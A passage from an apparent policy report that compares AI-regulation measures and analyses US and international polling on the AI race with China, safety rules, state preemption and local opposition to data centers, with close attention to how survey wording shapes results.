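| EU postponement | Adopted | Rules for general-purpose models, privacy and discrimination law | High-risk duties start automatically |
| South Korea's grace period | In force | All duties, without fines | Government starts to impose fines |

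The executive order is the weakest of these measures and the easiest to undo. A veto is nearly as easy to get past, and California's legislature did so within a year. The FRONTIER Act would be the hardest to reverse, but there would be less reason to reverse it because it replaces most of what it removes. The 2025 moratorium had the worst combination of terms, since it would have lasted ten years and put nothing in place of the laws it blocked.

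The usefulness of an expiry date depends on what happens by default when it arrives. Europe's high-risk rules will begin in December 2027 unless legislators vote for a further delay. Under the moratorium, states could have enforced their AI laws again after ten years, but by then those laws would probably have been badly out of date. The June draft falls between these two. After three years, states could legislate again while the federal audits continued, and companies that wanted to keep a single set of rules would have to ask Congress to renew the limit on state laws. Congress kept renewing the internet tax ban until it became permanent, so states could not count on getting their powers back, but legislators could demand stricter federal rules in return for renewing the limit.

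## How national publics respond

Most Americans want their country to lead the world in AI, and most would also accept slower progress in exchange for safety rules, so both sides of the regulation debate can cite polls. A person can consistently hold both views. The race argument depends on how much of a lead people would give up for safety, and how much safety they would give up for a lead, but few pollsters ask about this.

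### How much people care about leading

In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 72% chose 6 or more. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026 only 43% of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important for the country to lead in developing AI.

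Most of the difference between the Pew and RAND figures comes from which answers each organization counted, rather than from a collapse in enthusiasm. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists all five answers: 22% said extremely important, 21% very, 34% somewhat, 13% not too and 9% not at all. Counting the "somewhat" answers raises the total from 43% to 77%. RAND's figure falls just as sharply if only the two highest ratings are counted.

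| Survey | Wide definition of "important" | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2025 | 72% (6 to 10) | 44% (9 or 10) |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | 77% (at least somewhat) | 43% (extremely or very) |

These pairings are rough. A person who says "somewhat important" might choose 5 or 7 on the other scale, and RAND asked about using AI as well as developing it, so the two surveys can't show whether opinion changed.

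RAND answers "a resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans see AI as a contest the country must win, but the survey results don't support so strong a claim. About 28% of respondents chose 5 or lower on the rating scale, and none had to rank AI leadership against other goals, such as lower electricity bills or safer products.

RAND found that people who knew more about AI rated American leadership in it as more important, even after adjusting for age, sex and education, but they were no more worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND infers that many Americans want their country to lead because of what the technology offers, while their worry about China reflects their general view of China. If that's right, the claim that a rule will slow American AI and the claim that it will help China appeal to different concerns, although politicians usually treat them as the same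 argument.

Many Americans are unsure which country is ahead in AI, and those with an opinion mostly think it is China. Pew Research Center found that 36% considered China more advanced in developing AI and 12% the United States, while 18% called them about equal and 33% were not sure. The best American models were several months ahead at the time. The same mistake appeared in a 2018 survey, in which 52% of Americans rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world and 46% said the same of U.S. research, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

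Another poll's results seem to conflict with Pew's. The British firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over half of its American respondents saw the United States as the dominant AI superpower, according to *People around the world see a winner on AI*. People in 11 of the other countries, including Britain, France and Canada, named China. The polls may differ because people distinguish between being a dominant power and having the most advanced technology. Pew also let people answer that they were unsure or that the countries were level, but that explains the gap only if about three quarters of the people who gave those answers would otherwise have chosen the United States.

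Whether people think their country leads in AI could affect how they respond to the race argument. A warning about losing the lead makes little sense to someone who thinks it is already lost. That person might want looser rules in order to catch up, or might conclude that light regulation hasn't worked. None of these polls tested which conclusion people draw.

### Rules against speed

When pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety rules and faster development, people favor the rules by wide margins. In March 2025, Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, found that 62% of voters wanted strict rules even if these slowed innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules (*How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*). Gallup found a wider margin that year, 80% to 9%, for keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed (Vigers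 and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In a Fox News poll of 1,002 voters, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

Gallup conducted the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after his AI commission closed. The organization exists to help the United States win its technological competition with China, so it had no obvious interest in finding that 80% of Americans would accept slower AI development. The question's wording may have raised that figure, because people who chose speed also had to accept "reducing" the rules on data security, which few people want.

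The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, has asked the most questions of this kind. In its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 69% wanted the government to focus on reviewing advanced models before release, and 19% wanted it to focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the review option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, while the speed option named no comparable danger that fast development might prevent, such as a Chinese advantage in cyberwarfare. A supporter of the race argument could fairly call the question lopsided.

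An earlier poll by the same institute, in June 2024, did mention China. According to TIME, 50% of respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

| Poll | More caution | More speed | Foreign rival in the question |
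|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | 62% | 20% | None |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall), 2025 | 80% | 9% | None |
| Fox News (Balara), May 2026 | 80% | 19% | None |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 69% | 19% | "Foreign competitors" |
| AI Policy Institute (TIME), June 2024 | 50% | 23% | China |

Most of these questions therefore provide little evidence of how people view the race argument. They set safety against innovation, which people may see as mostly benefiting technology companies. Another question in the 2026 poll suggests that this matters. Asked for their main goal in AI policy, 71% of respondents chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, and only 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. The same sample preferred safety review to speed by 50 points.

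The poll question closest to the argument politicians make comes from an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it on those terms. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a March poll that also found more support for guardrails than for leading China in technology, but didn't make people choose between the two goals. The poll's sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, represents musicians, writers and actors who want protection from AI companies.

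In Gallup's survey, 79% of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% of the same sample would keep the rules even if they slowed development. Those figures add up to 159%, so at least 59% must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because these respondents may think that the country can tolerate a delay or that the rules would cause very little delay.

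The pollsters in effect asked people to compare the two sides of the inequality *p* × *V* > *H* without telling them how likely the country was to lose its lead (*p*), what would follow if it did (*V*) or how much harm the rules would prevent (*H*). Respondents had to make their own guesses. Someone who would accept a month's delay might refuse a two-year one, but both delays would count as "slower." The polls show that most voters aren't willing to drop safety rules at the mere mention of a race, but not whether they would accept a particular licensing law that put China ahead.

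Small changes in wording also affect support. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the eight versions in the June 2026 poll. Support was lowest for government testing of models for national security risks, after people read that this could slow American AI development and give the government too much influence over companies. It was highest for mandatory safety standards when the only alternative was no regulation of developers. Few politicians openly propose that alternative, so the 78% figure is less informative.

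### Older people want to lead and want rules

Groups that are keener on winning the AI race are only sometimes less keen on rules. The pattern roughly holds between men and women, but only slightly between the two parties. Among age groups, those keener on winning are also keener on rules.

| Group | Leading is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | Protect the public before innovation (Balara) | More concerned than excited about AI (AI Policy Institute) |
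|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 (under 35 in the last column) | 26% | 66% | 41% |
| 65 and over | 56% | 88% | 73% |
| Men | 50% | not reported | 47% |
| Women | 36% | not reported | 65% |
| Republicans | 54% | 77% | 52% |
| Democrats | 34% | 83% | 61% |

Older Americans are more than twice as likely as young adults to care strongly about their country leading in AI, but they are also the most worried about AI and the most likely to put protecting the public first. They may take both national power and public safety more seriously. Young adults are less interested in either, though most still favor safeguards.

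Republicans and Democrats are 20 points apart on AI leadership but only six apart on protecting the public. Change Research found a similar gap on leadership in 2025, when 80% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called preserving the American lead over China a worthwhile goal. Republican voters' desire to beat China does not mean that most of them want weaker AI rules.

### What people make of the argument itself

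The Institute for Family Studies, which has warned against overriding state AI laws, asked American voters whether they agreed with quotations from well-known people, without naming the speakers. In one, David Sacks said the country had to "do everything we can to help our companies win," cut red tape and become the easiest place to build AI infrastructure. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that 35% of voters agreed and 21% disagreed.

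About 44% neither agreed nor disagreed. The quotation did better than one from Marc Andreessen calling AI development a moral obligation, with which 32% of voters agreed and 31% disagreed. It did about as well as one from Sam Altman on scientific progress (38% to 18%). Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment did much better, with 60% agreeing. The institute chose the quotations, and a call for moral discernment is easier to agree with than a policy.

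Sacks's words are also an imperfect test of the race argument because they don't mention China or safety, and they combine several proposals. Someone who wants AI companies to win but doesn't want a data center nearby, for example, has no good answer to give. The largest group of voters took neither side on this version of the argument.

The most direct evidence that the China argument can change minds comes from an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group founded by Newt Gingrich, the former Republican House speaker. The group asked people whether they preferred policies that limited rapid AI development or allowed it. It then asked about the threat of the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI, and repeated the first question.

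| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer limits | 66% | 50% |
| Prefer rapid development | 19% | 33% |

The lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17. That is a large change for a few survey questions to produce, and some evidence that the race argument affects public opinion. But there was no control group that answered the same question twice without hearing about China in between. Some respondents probably guessed what the pollster wanted, and others may have changed their answers because they had thought about the subject for longer. They also weren't reminded of the case for limits, as they would be in a real debate.

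Even so, limits stayed ahead, by 50% to 33%. The AI Policy Institute, whose politics are quite different, found them ahead by 50% to 23% in the 2024 question that mentioned China. Questions that leave China out have usually produced wider margins. The questions differ in many other ways, so this pattern only suggests that the race argument reduces support for AI rules without eliminating their lead.

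People can also find an argument against a regulation convincing and still support the regulation. University of Maryland researchers gave people arguments for and against requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI systems that make decisions. Most people found the objection about government overreach and companies' privacy convincing, yet 74% still supported the requirement, with almost no difference between the parties. A message test that reported only how many people found the objection convincing would have suggested more opposition than there was.

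### Whether China would hold back

Some people worry less about how fast AI is developed than about whether China would accept any limits on it. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement setting such limits.

Distrust of China doesn't always lead people to oppose AI rules. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups to find persuasive arguments for AI safety rules. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Focus groups are too small to show how common that view is.

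National polls on cooperation vary more than those on domestic rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it. Respondents had first read the objection that China would "continue developing AI without restrictions," although China does restrict chatbots. Balara reports a much closer result from May, with 51% for coordinating with other countries and 49% for acting independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. Republicans supported cooperation by 49% to 33% in the AI Policy Institute's poll, possibly because its question described specific dangers and shared standards.

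### Few voters want to silence the states

Federal preemption of state AI laws is unpopular, at least when the poll question doesn't mention federal rules that would replace them. The Institute for Family Studies polled between 1,000 and 2,000 voters on preemption in each of June, September and November 2025, and found strong opposition in both parties. The headlines on the June and November results put the margin at three to one. A later survey by the institute found that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home.

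The AI Policy Institute gave people three options in June 2026:

| | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States may regulate AI until Congress passes a law | 50% | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| States may set their own AI rules | 20% | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| States may not regulate AI | 16% | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| Not sure | 14% | 11% | 13% | 19% |

The AI Policy Institute adds the first two rows and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of a national standard could just as reasonably add the first and third rows and conclude that 66% seem willing to let states stop regulating once Congress has acted. The poll is bad news for anyone who wants another moratorium with nothing to replace state laws, but much less so for the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which would limit state powers in exchange for federal rules.

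The question didn't mention China, so it can't show how many people would change their minds after hearing that a patchwork of state laws helps a rival. Trump made that argument in November 2025, and the Institute for Family Studies found that opposition that month was no weaker than in June. This is a weak test of the argument's effect, though, because few voters may have heard it.

### Experiments on rivalry

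Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment on the race as part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some read nothing more, while each of the others read one of three short news articles:

- A senior security official said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
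- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for AI that would serve all of humanity.

Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep from falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work with China to avoid the dangers, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

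The article about staying ahead, which is closest to the race argument, made little difference to either answer. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing support for military investment. GovAI reports a 27% reduction but doesn't say whether this means percentage points, a share of the original support or a fraction of a point on the answer scale, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

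The result doesn't prove that appeals to competition fail. The comparison group had already read about an arms race, so the others may have learned little new from the article. A survey of that size, divided into four groups, could also miss an effect of a few points. And Zhang and Dafoe asked about military spending and cooperation with China, not about safety rules for companies.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg carried out the largest recent experiment, a conjoint study of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules,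 and whether the rules were national or international.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much. The 12 points understate the preference slightly, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, and the choice could not depend on it. In the remaining 57% the gap must have been about

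12 / 0.57 ≈ 21 points

so people chose safety over innovation roughly 60% of the time when they had to pick. That is a clear preference, but a much weaker one than the 80% to 9% in Gallup's poll. Respondents had other features to think about, and they had read balanced descriptions of AI's benefits and risks first. The conjoint figure is probably a better guide to how people would judge a real proposal, which always comes with other features.

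The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and more modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had no preference, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. This is weak evidence that Chinese people put safety first, and no evidence that they put innovation first. Chinese respondents also expressed some of the strongest general support for regulating AI. In a separate survey, the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, 80% of students expected AI to do more good than harm, but only 6% opposed government regulation.

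People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the two countries that lead in AI: Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg think that a country's competitive position may explain the difference. None of the proposals mentioned a rival or a lead, so the experiment can't show whether people's preference for safety would change if they were told that a rival would benefit.

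A study in China comes closer to testing whether rivalry makes people give up protections. In *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) randomly reminded some Chinese internet users of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Those users became more willing to share their personal data with private companies, especially men and those who had been to college. They also became more likely to see data as important to Chinese companies' success in AI. Lee and colleagues attribute the change to nationalism.

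This is good evidence that reminding people of foreign competition can make them less cautious about technology companies. But sharing one's own data is different from wanting the government to drop a safety rule that protects everyone, and Americans may react differently. Still, the reasoning resembles Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning about facial recognition.

American researchers have also tested whether people accept limits on civil liberties more readily when a politically friendly source warns them about China. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) describes an October 2023 experiment in which 3,281 adults read a think-tank report about Chinese spying, cyberattacks and military expansion. The only difference between groups was whether the report called the think tank Democratic-leaning, Republican-leaning or nonpartisan. Respondents then gave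 their views on six subjects, including social media bans and whether the president could ignore the Supreme Court on national security.

The results were mixed. When the source was nonpartisan, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of politicians who wanted to ban certain social media platforms, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.2 when the source leaned Democratic. This roughly fits the idea that people trust their own side's warnings. But Republicans became less willing to let the president ignore the Court when the warning came from their own side, probably because Joe Biden was president. In other experiments that bin Oslan reviews, foreign threats likewise neither united the parties nor drove them further apart. Everyone in this experiment read about a Chinese threat, so the results can't show whether the threat itself made people more willing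 to give up their liberties.

### The experiment nobody seems to have published

No strong published experiment appears to isolate the effect of the race argument on support for AI rules. In such an experiment, researchers would describe one specific rule to all participants, such as a 30-day safety test before release, and tell a random half that the rule could help China take the lead.

It would not be hard to run. The number of people needed in each group is about

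*n* = 7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are the shares who support the rule without and with the sentence about China. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% standard. If support fell from 65% to 60%, *n* would be about 1,470, or nearly 3,000 people in all. Change Research's April 2026 poll was almost that large, so a pollster could have had a reasonable answer just by giving half its respondents a different version of the question.

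A third group could read the warning together with a reply, for example that the test would use up one month of a lead of at least four months, since voters in a real campaign hear from both sides. Other groups could see different delays, from a week to a year, to find how long a delay has to be before support falls. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasts. Until somebody runs such an experiment, politicians who say that voters will abandon AI rules once they hear about China and opponents who say that the argument doesn't work are both guessing.

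## How residents respond when the race is the reason for a data center

Most Americans, including many who want their country to lead in AI, oppose building a data center near their home. Residents have more to accept here than in a debate over safety tests, because they would live near a large building with power lines, noise and demand for water. Many people tell pollsters that competition with China is a good reason to build, but local concerns lead by 20 points or more when pollsters set the two against each other.

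### Opposition from 2025 to November 2026

Repeated polls give the clearest evidence of a change. Heatmap Pro, a data service from the climate news outlet Heatmap, asked voters four times in a year about a data center near where they live. In August 2025, 43% supported one and 42% opposed it, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition rose to 51% the following February, 70% in May and 75% in August, with more than half of the increase coming between February and May.

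The longest series is from Change Research (2026), whose respondents supported local data centers by 51% to 26% in March 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares two surveys taken about four months apart. A third series, in POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026), covers sites within three miles of home. The newest poll, in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, was taken November 15–17, after the midterms, and found that 35% still supported local construction.

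| Pollster | Opposed at first | Opposed most recently |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Heatmap Pro (NationofChange) | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) |
| POLITICO | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Rasmussen Reports | 52% (July 2026) | 57% (November 2026) |

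All five series rise, though their levels differ. *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* (Bordelon and Miller, 2026) still described most voters as indifferent or even mildly positive in February 2026. Voters have also turned against data centers in Virginia, which has more of them than any other state. The share of voters there who would be comfortable with a new one in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review.

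### Why two polls a month apart disagreed

A Harvard survey in November 2025 found 32% opposed to a data center in their area and 40% in favor, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). A Caltech survey in the first days of December found more than 60% opposed. Both surveyed members of an online panel run by the polling firm YouGov. Sampling error could account for about four points of the gap of more than 28 points in opposition. Judging by Change Research's figures for that year, a month of rising opposition could account for perhaps three more.

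Harvard surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, while Caltech surveyed 2,247 registered voters, who may have heard more about the controversy. This slight difference in samples is unlikely to have doubled the opposition.

The difference in answer options mattered less than one might expect. Harvard's scale had a neutral midpoint, and 28% of people took neither side. Caltech offered "not sure", and just over a quarter chose it. Because these groups were about the same size, the gap between the surveys comes from the people who did take a side. Support was 40% in the Harvard survey and at most about 15% in the Caltech survey.

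The remaining difference between the surveys is their wording. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), Harvard's own account of its survey, describes questions about a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a large warehouse. That survey also asked how a large facility would affect jobs, growth, pollution and prices. Clark and Halsey's *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (2026) asked about a "hyperscale" data center used to train AI. Respondents were first told that one such site in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a month, with no mention of jobs or taxes.

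The word "AI" probably made only a small difference. Tom's Hardware's *Survey shows that nearly half of Americans don't want new data centers* describes another November 2025 survey, in which 47% opposed AI data centers, about midway between the other two results. But Change Research tested the word directly, by describing data centers with or without a mention of AI. Opposition to building them nationally was 55% with the mention and 51% without it, and the difference for local ones was minimal. The size of the site and the figures on water and electricity seem more likely to explain Caltech's result, though Caltech's survey can't prove this because every respondent saw those figures.

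Later surveys show how much the form of a question still matters. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a poll from March 2026. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reports a University of Virginia survey from June. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports an August poll that the think tank, which wants more data centers, worked on with Public First.

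| Survey | Oppose | Support | Neither | Opponents among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, November 2025 (Axios) | 32% | 40% | 28% | 44% |
| Caltech, December 2025 (Clark and Halsey) | over 60% | under 15% | over 25% | over 80% |
| Gallup, March 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 72% |
| University of Virginia, June 2026 (National Security Institute) | 65% | under 20% | over 15% | over 76% |
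| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% | 25% | 81% |
| ITIF, August 2026 | 46% | 26% | 28% | 64% |

Among people who took a side, Annenberg's respondents were more heavily opposed to data centers than Gallup's, even though Gallup found higher opposition overall (71% versus 61%). Gallup offered four answers, two for and two against, which led almost everyone to take a side.

ITIF found 46% opposed in the same week that Heatmap Pro found 75% opposed. ITIF asked about ten kinds of development, from housing to power plants, and the Harvard survey also covered several. Those two surveys found the least opposition, perhaps because people judge a data center more calmly as one item on a list. Even so, the data center came last of ITIF's ten in net support, 22 points behind a power plant.

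### What happens when pollsters mention China

The most detailed test of the race argument is in the Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026). The center, a policy group that wants data centers built, read eight arguments for them to 1,010 registered voters in May and asked after each one whether it made them more or less likely to support construction. An argument's net score is the share who said more likely minus the share who said less likely.

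| Argument | Net score |
|---|---|
| New data centers bring their own power and recycle water | +37 |
| The taxes they pay lower their neighbors' property taxes | +36 |
| Construction creates blue-collar jobs | +35 |
| AI keeps prices low | +33 |
| AI keeps the economy growing | +31 |
| China will otherwise win the AI arms race | +30 |
| Data centers also make streaming and email cheap | +26 |
| Americans' photos and passwords will otherwise end up in China | +24 |

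By this measure the race argument is mediocre, but all eight arguments did well, and it trails the best by only seven points.

The race argument did much worse when people had to weigh it against local concerns. The Rainey Center told the same voters that companies might build data centers abroad, "including China", if the United States built too few. Given that choice, 48% wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if more data centers went overseas, while 28% wanted to make building at home easier. The margin grew from 10 points in February to 20. Republicans split evenly at 39%, while Democrats put local concerns first by 55% to 22% and independents by 50% to 18%.

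Beating China also came last when voters ranked seven priorities for data centers. A supporter of the race argument could object that "overseas" might mean a friendly country such as Canada, but this ranking named China. Only 10% of voters put beating China first, fewer than the 14% expected from random ranking, and 36% put it last. Keeping Americans' personal data from foreign governments ranked much higher, in second place, just behind protecting local land and water. Some voters evidently worry about China but see the danger as spying rather than losing a race.

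The Center Square's *Data center opposition more important than competition with China* reports a June poll in which 54% of 2,585 registered voters thought more data centers were not worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% called them important for national security and competing with China. Even Trump voters leaned slightly against building, by 44% to 41%. The pollster, Mike Noble, blamed poor messaging by supporters of the argument about competing with China. That may be part of the reason, but the poll question itself presented that argument to respondents.

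Both polls asked about data centers in the United States generally, where opposition is milder than it is to a site nearby. *Data Centers Have an AI Problem* (2026), from Escalent, a research firm that advises utilities, comes closer to the decision residents face. The firm surveyed 3,417 people in March, in 13 states where companies are building heavily, and 58% said American competitiveness in AI was extremely or very important to them. Yet when asked how they would react to learning that a local data center supported AI, 26% said they would be more supportive, 25% said less, and 43% said it would make no difference. Mentioning AI therefore produced almost no net gain in support, though the question tested only half of the race argument because it didn't mention China.

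The president's strongest supporters are also more likely to support AI development than a data center near their homes. In a CNBC poll in October, nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% wanted a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of home, and 40% would oppose it.

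Some people may not accept that AI helps against China. Annenberg asked how AI would affect 13 areas of American life, and competition with China scored a net −38. It isn't clear what respondents meant. Some may expect China to win, and others may expect AI to make the rivalry more dangerous. Either group would see a data center as a poor remedy.

### Why a score of +30 doesn't mean 30 points

Much of a score like this can come from people who already liked data centers, or from opponents who now object a little less firmly. Before the Rainey Center's voters heard the arguments, 29% had a favorable view of data centers, 48% an unfavorable one, and 23% no clear view. Suppose that every supporter answered "more likely", along with a third of the undecided, while 7% of all voters answered "less likely". The net score would be

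29 + 8 − 7 = +30

without a single opponent having changed sides.

Respondents also can't reliably report an argument's effect on them, because they don't know how they would have answered without it. It is easy to call a reasonable sentence persuasive when nobody rebuts it, as somebody would in a real hearing. The highest-scoring argument asserts that new data centers bring their own power instead of drawing on the grid, but Clark and Halsey call grid connection the main bottleneck for big operators. A message test measures how much people would like a claim to be true, and a resident who knows the claim is false may trust the speaker less after hearing it.

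The Rainey Center repeated one question about AI in general at the end of its survey. By then, voters had heard three replies to the fear that AI destroys jobs, and the share more concerned about AI's risks than excited by its possibilities had risen from 57% to 59%.

Random assignment avoids these problems. Clark and Halsey told a third of their sample that the Iowa site's water would fill 17 Olympic pools or supply seven golf courses for a month, told another third how many homes its electricity could supply, and gave the rest no comparison. Opposition was about the same in all three groups. With around 750 people in each, the survey could have missed an effect of up to about seven points, but it would have detected one of 30 points. The Rainey Center got a net +31 by telling people how data centers recycle water. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because they gave people different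 facts and "100,000 homes" may alarm people as much as it reassures them, but the gap is still a reason to discount self-reported shifts heavily.

As with AI rules, nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests the China argument for a particular data center. For now, the forced-choice questions are the better guide, because respondents at least have to weigh the race against something else.

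### A national benefit and a local burden

Wanting the United States to lead in AI makes little difference to how people feel about a data center nearby. Older Americans care much more about leading than young adults do, but in Annenberg's summer survey, 57% of those aged 65 and over opposed a local data center, compared with 70% of those under 30.

Residents oppose these projects partly because they bear much of the cost and receive little of the benefit. Suppose a data center is worth $1 billion to the country, spread evenly over 340 million people, and costs each of 20,000 neighbors $1,000 in noise, higher bills and lost countryside. The neighbors lose $20 million in total, so building it is still a good idea overall, but each neighbor's share of the benefit is only about $3. A neighbor who accepts every premise of the race argument therefore still has a good reason to oppose the project,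 unless somebody compensates them.

National averages can hide local burdens. Lawfare points out, for example, that water is a serious problem in particular dry regions rather than everywhere. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of discussions on Reddit, cites interviews and focus groups in which people accepted data centers as necessary for modern life but doubted that local benefits justified local burdens.

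One site also seems easy to replace. In the inequality *p* × *V* > *H*, *H* is now the burden on the neighbors and *p* is how much refusing this one building raises China's chance of taking the lead. If the developer can build in the next county, *p* is close to zero, and no description of how terrible losing would be can make up for that.

The best answer to this is that refusals add up. If every county leaves the building to the next one, nobody builds it. Daniel Castro, ITIF's president, says a country "cannot lead the world in AI while opposing the infrastructure" that leadership requires. A senior official in the Trump administration put it more bluntly in Sierra Club's *The Fight Over Data Centers*: "We can’t let NIMBYism undermine our ability to compete." (NIMBY stands for "not in my backyard.")

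The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion in projects. Clark and Halsey thought local opposition was a minor concern for the biggest operators, which mostly expand their existing sites, but they wrote in February, before most of the rise in opposition in Heatmap Pro's polls.

The official's word doesn't fit most opponents, though, because a NIMBY would accept a data center built near someone else. One opponent in Virginia told the Sierra Club that she was a "NOTE" (Not Over There, Either). In a February 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research, a progressive polling firm, 52% opposed data centers near any residential area, and only another 8% objected just to one in their own community. The figures come from Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). Climate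 Power campaigns for clean energy, but its politics don't easily explain why the second group is so small.

Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) describes a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners in which 8% of opponents lived near a data center. This much-quoted figure doesn't show whether living near one affects people's views, because it leaves out how many supporters do. If 8% of supporters also live near one, it makes no difference, and if 3% do, it makes a large one. The survey covered 6,872 voters and deliberately included extra people from five states with data center projects, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), so the comparison should be possible.

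In August, 51% of Americans thought building new data centers was bad for the country and 20% thought it was good, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). Many people, then, want the United States to lead in AI but don't want data centers built anywhere in the country, a position that the burden on people who live nearby can't explain.

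### Judging the industry as well as the building

To find out what people object to, researchers at the University of Virginia compared reactions to data centers with reactions to distribution warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills in an experiment. People seemed to judge the other three on their own advantages and drawbacks, but the National Security Institute concludes that with a data center they were "passing judgment on the AI industry at large." Its summary gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unknown.

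Other polls fit that conclusion. Gallup found that 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, while 71% opposed a data center. Echelon Insights' *What do voters actually think about data centers?* reports that voters would welcome a car factory, a steel factory or an Amazon warehouse, though steel factories are noisy. ITIF polled Americans on data centers built for different purposes. They supported building more for online banking, video and photo storage by 42% to 24%, but split 31% to 33% on building more to train AI models.

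This doesn't necessarily contradict Change Research's finding that the word "AI" hardly matters. Change Research's other version described only facilities that store and process information, which most people in 2026 probably assumed were for AI anyway. ITIF gave people a different purpose to think about.

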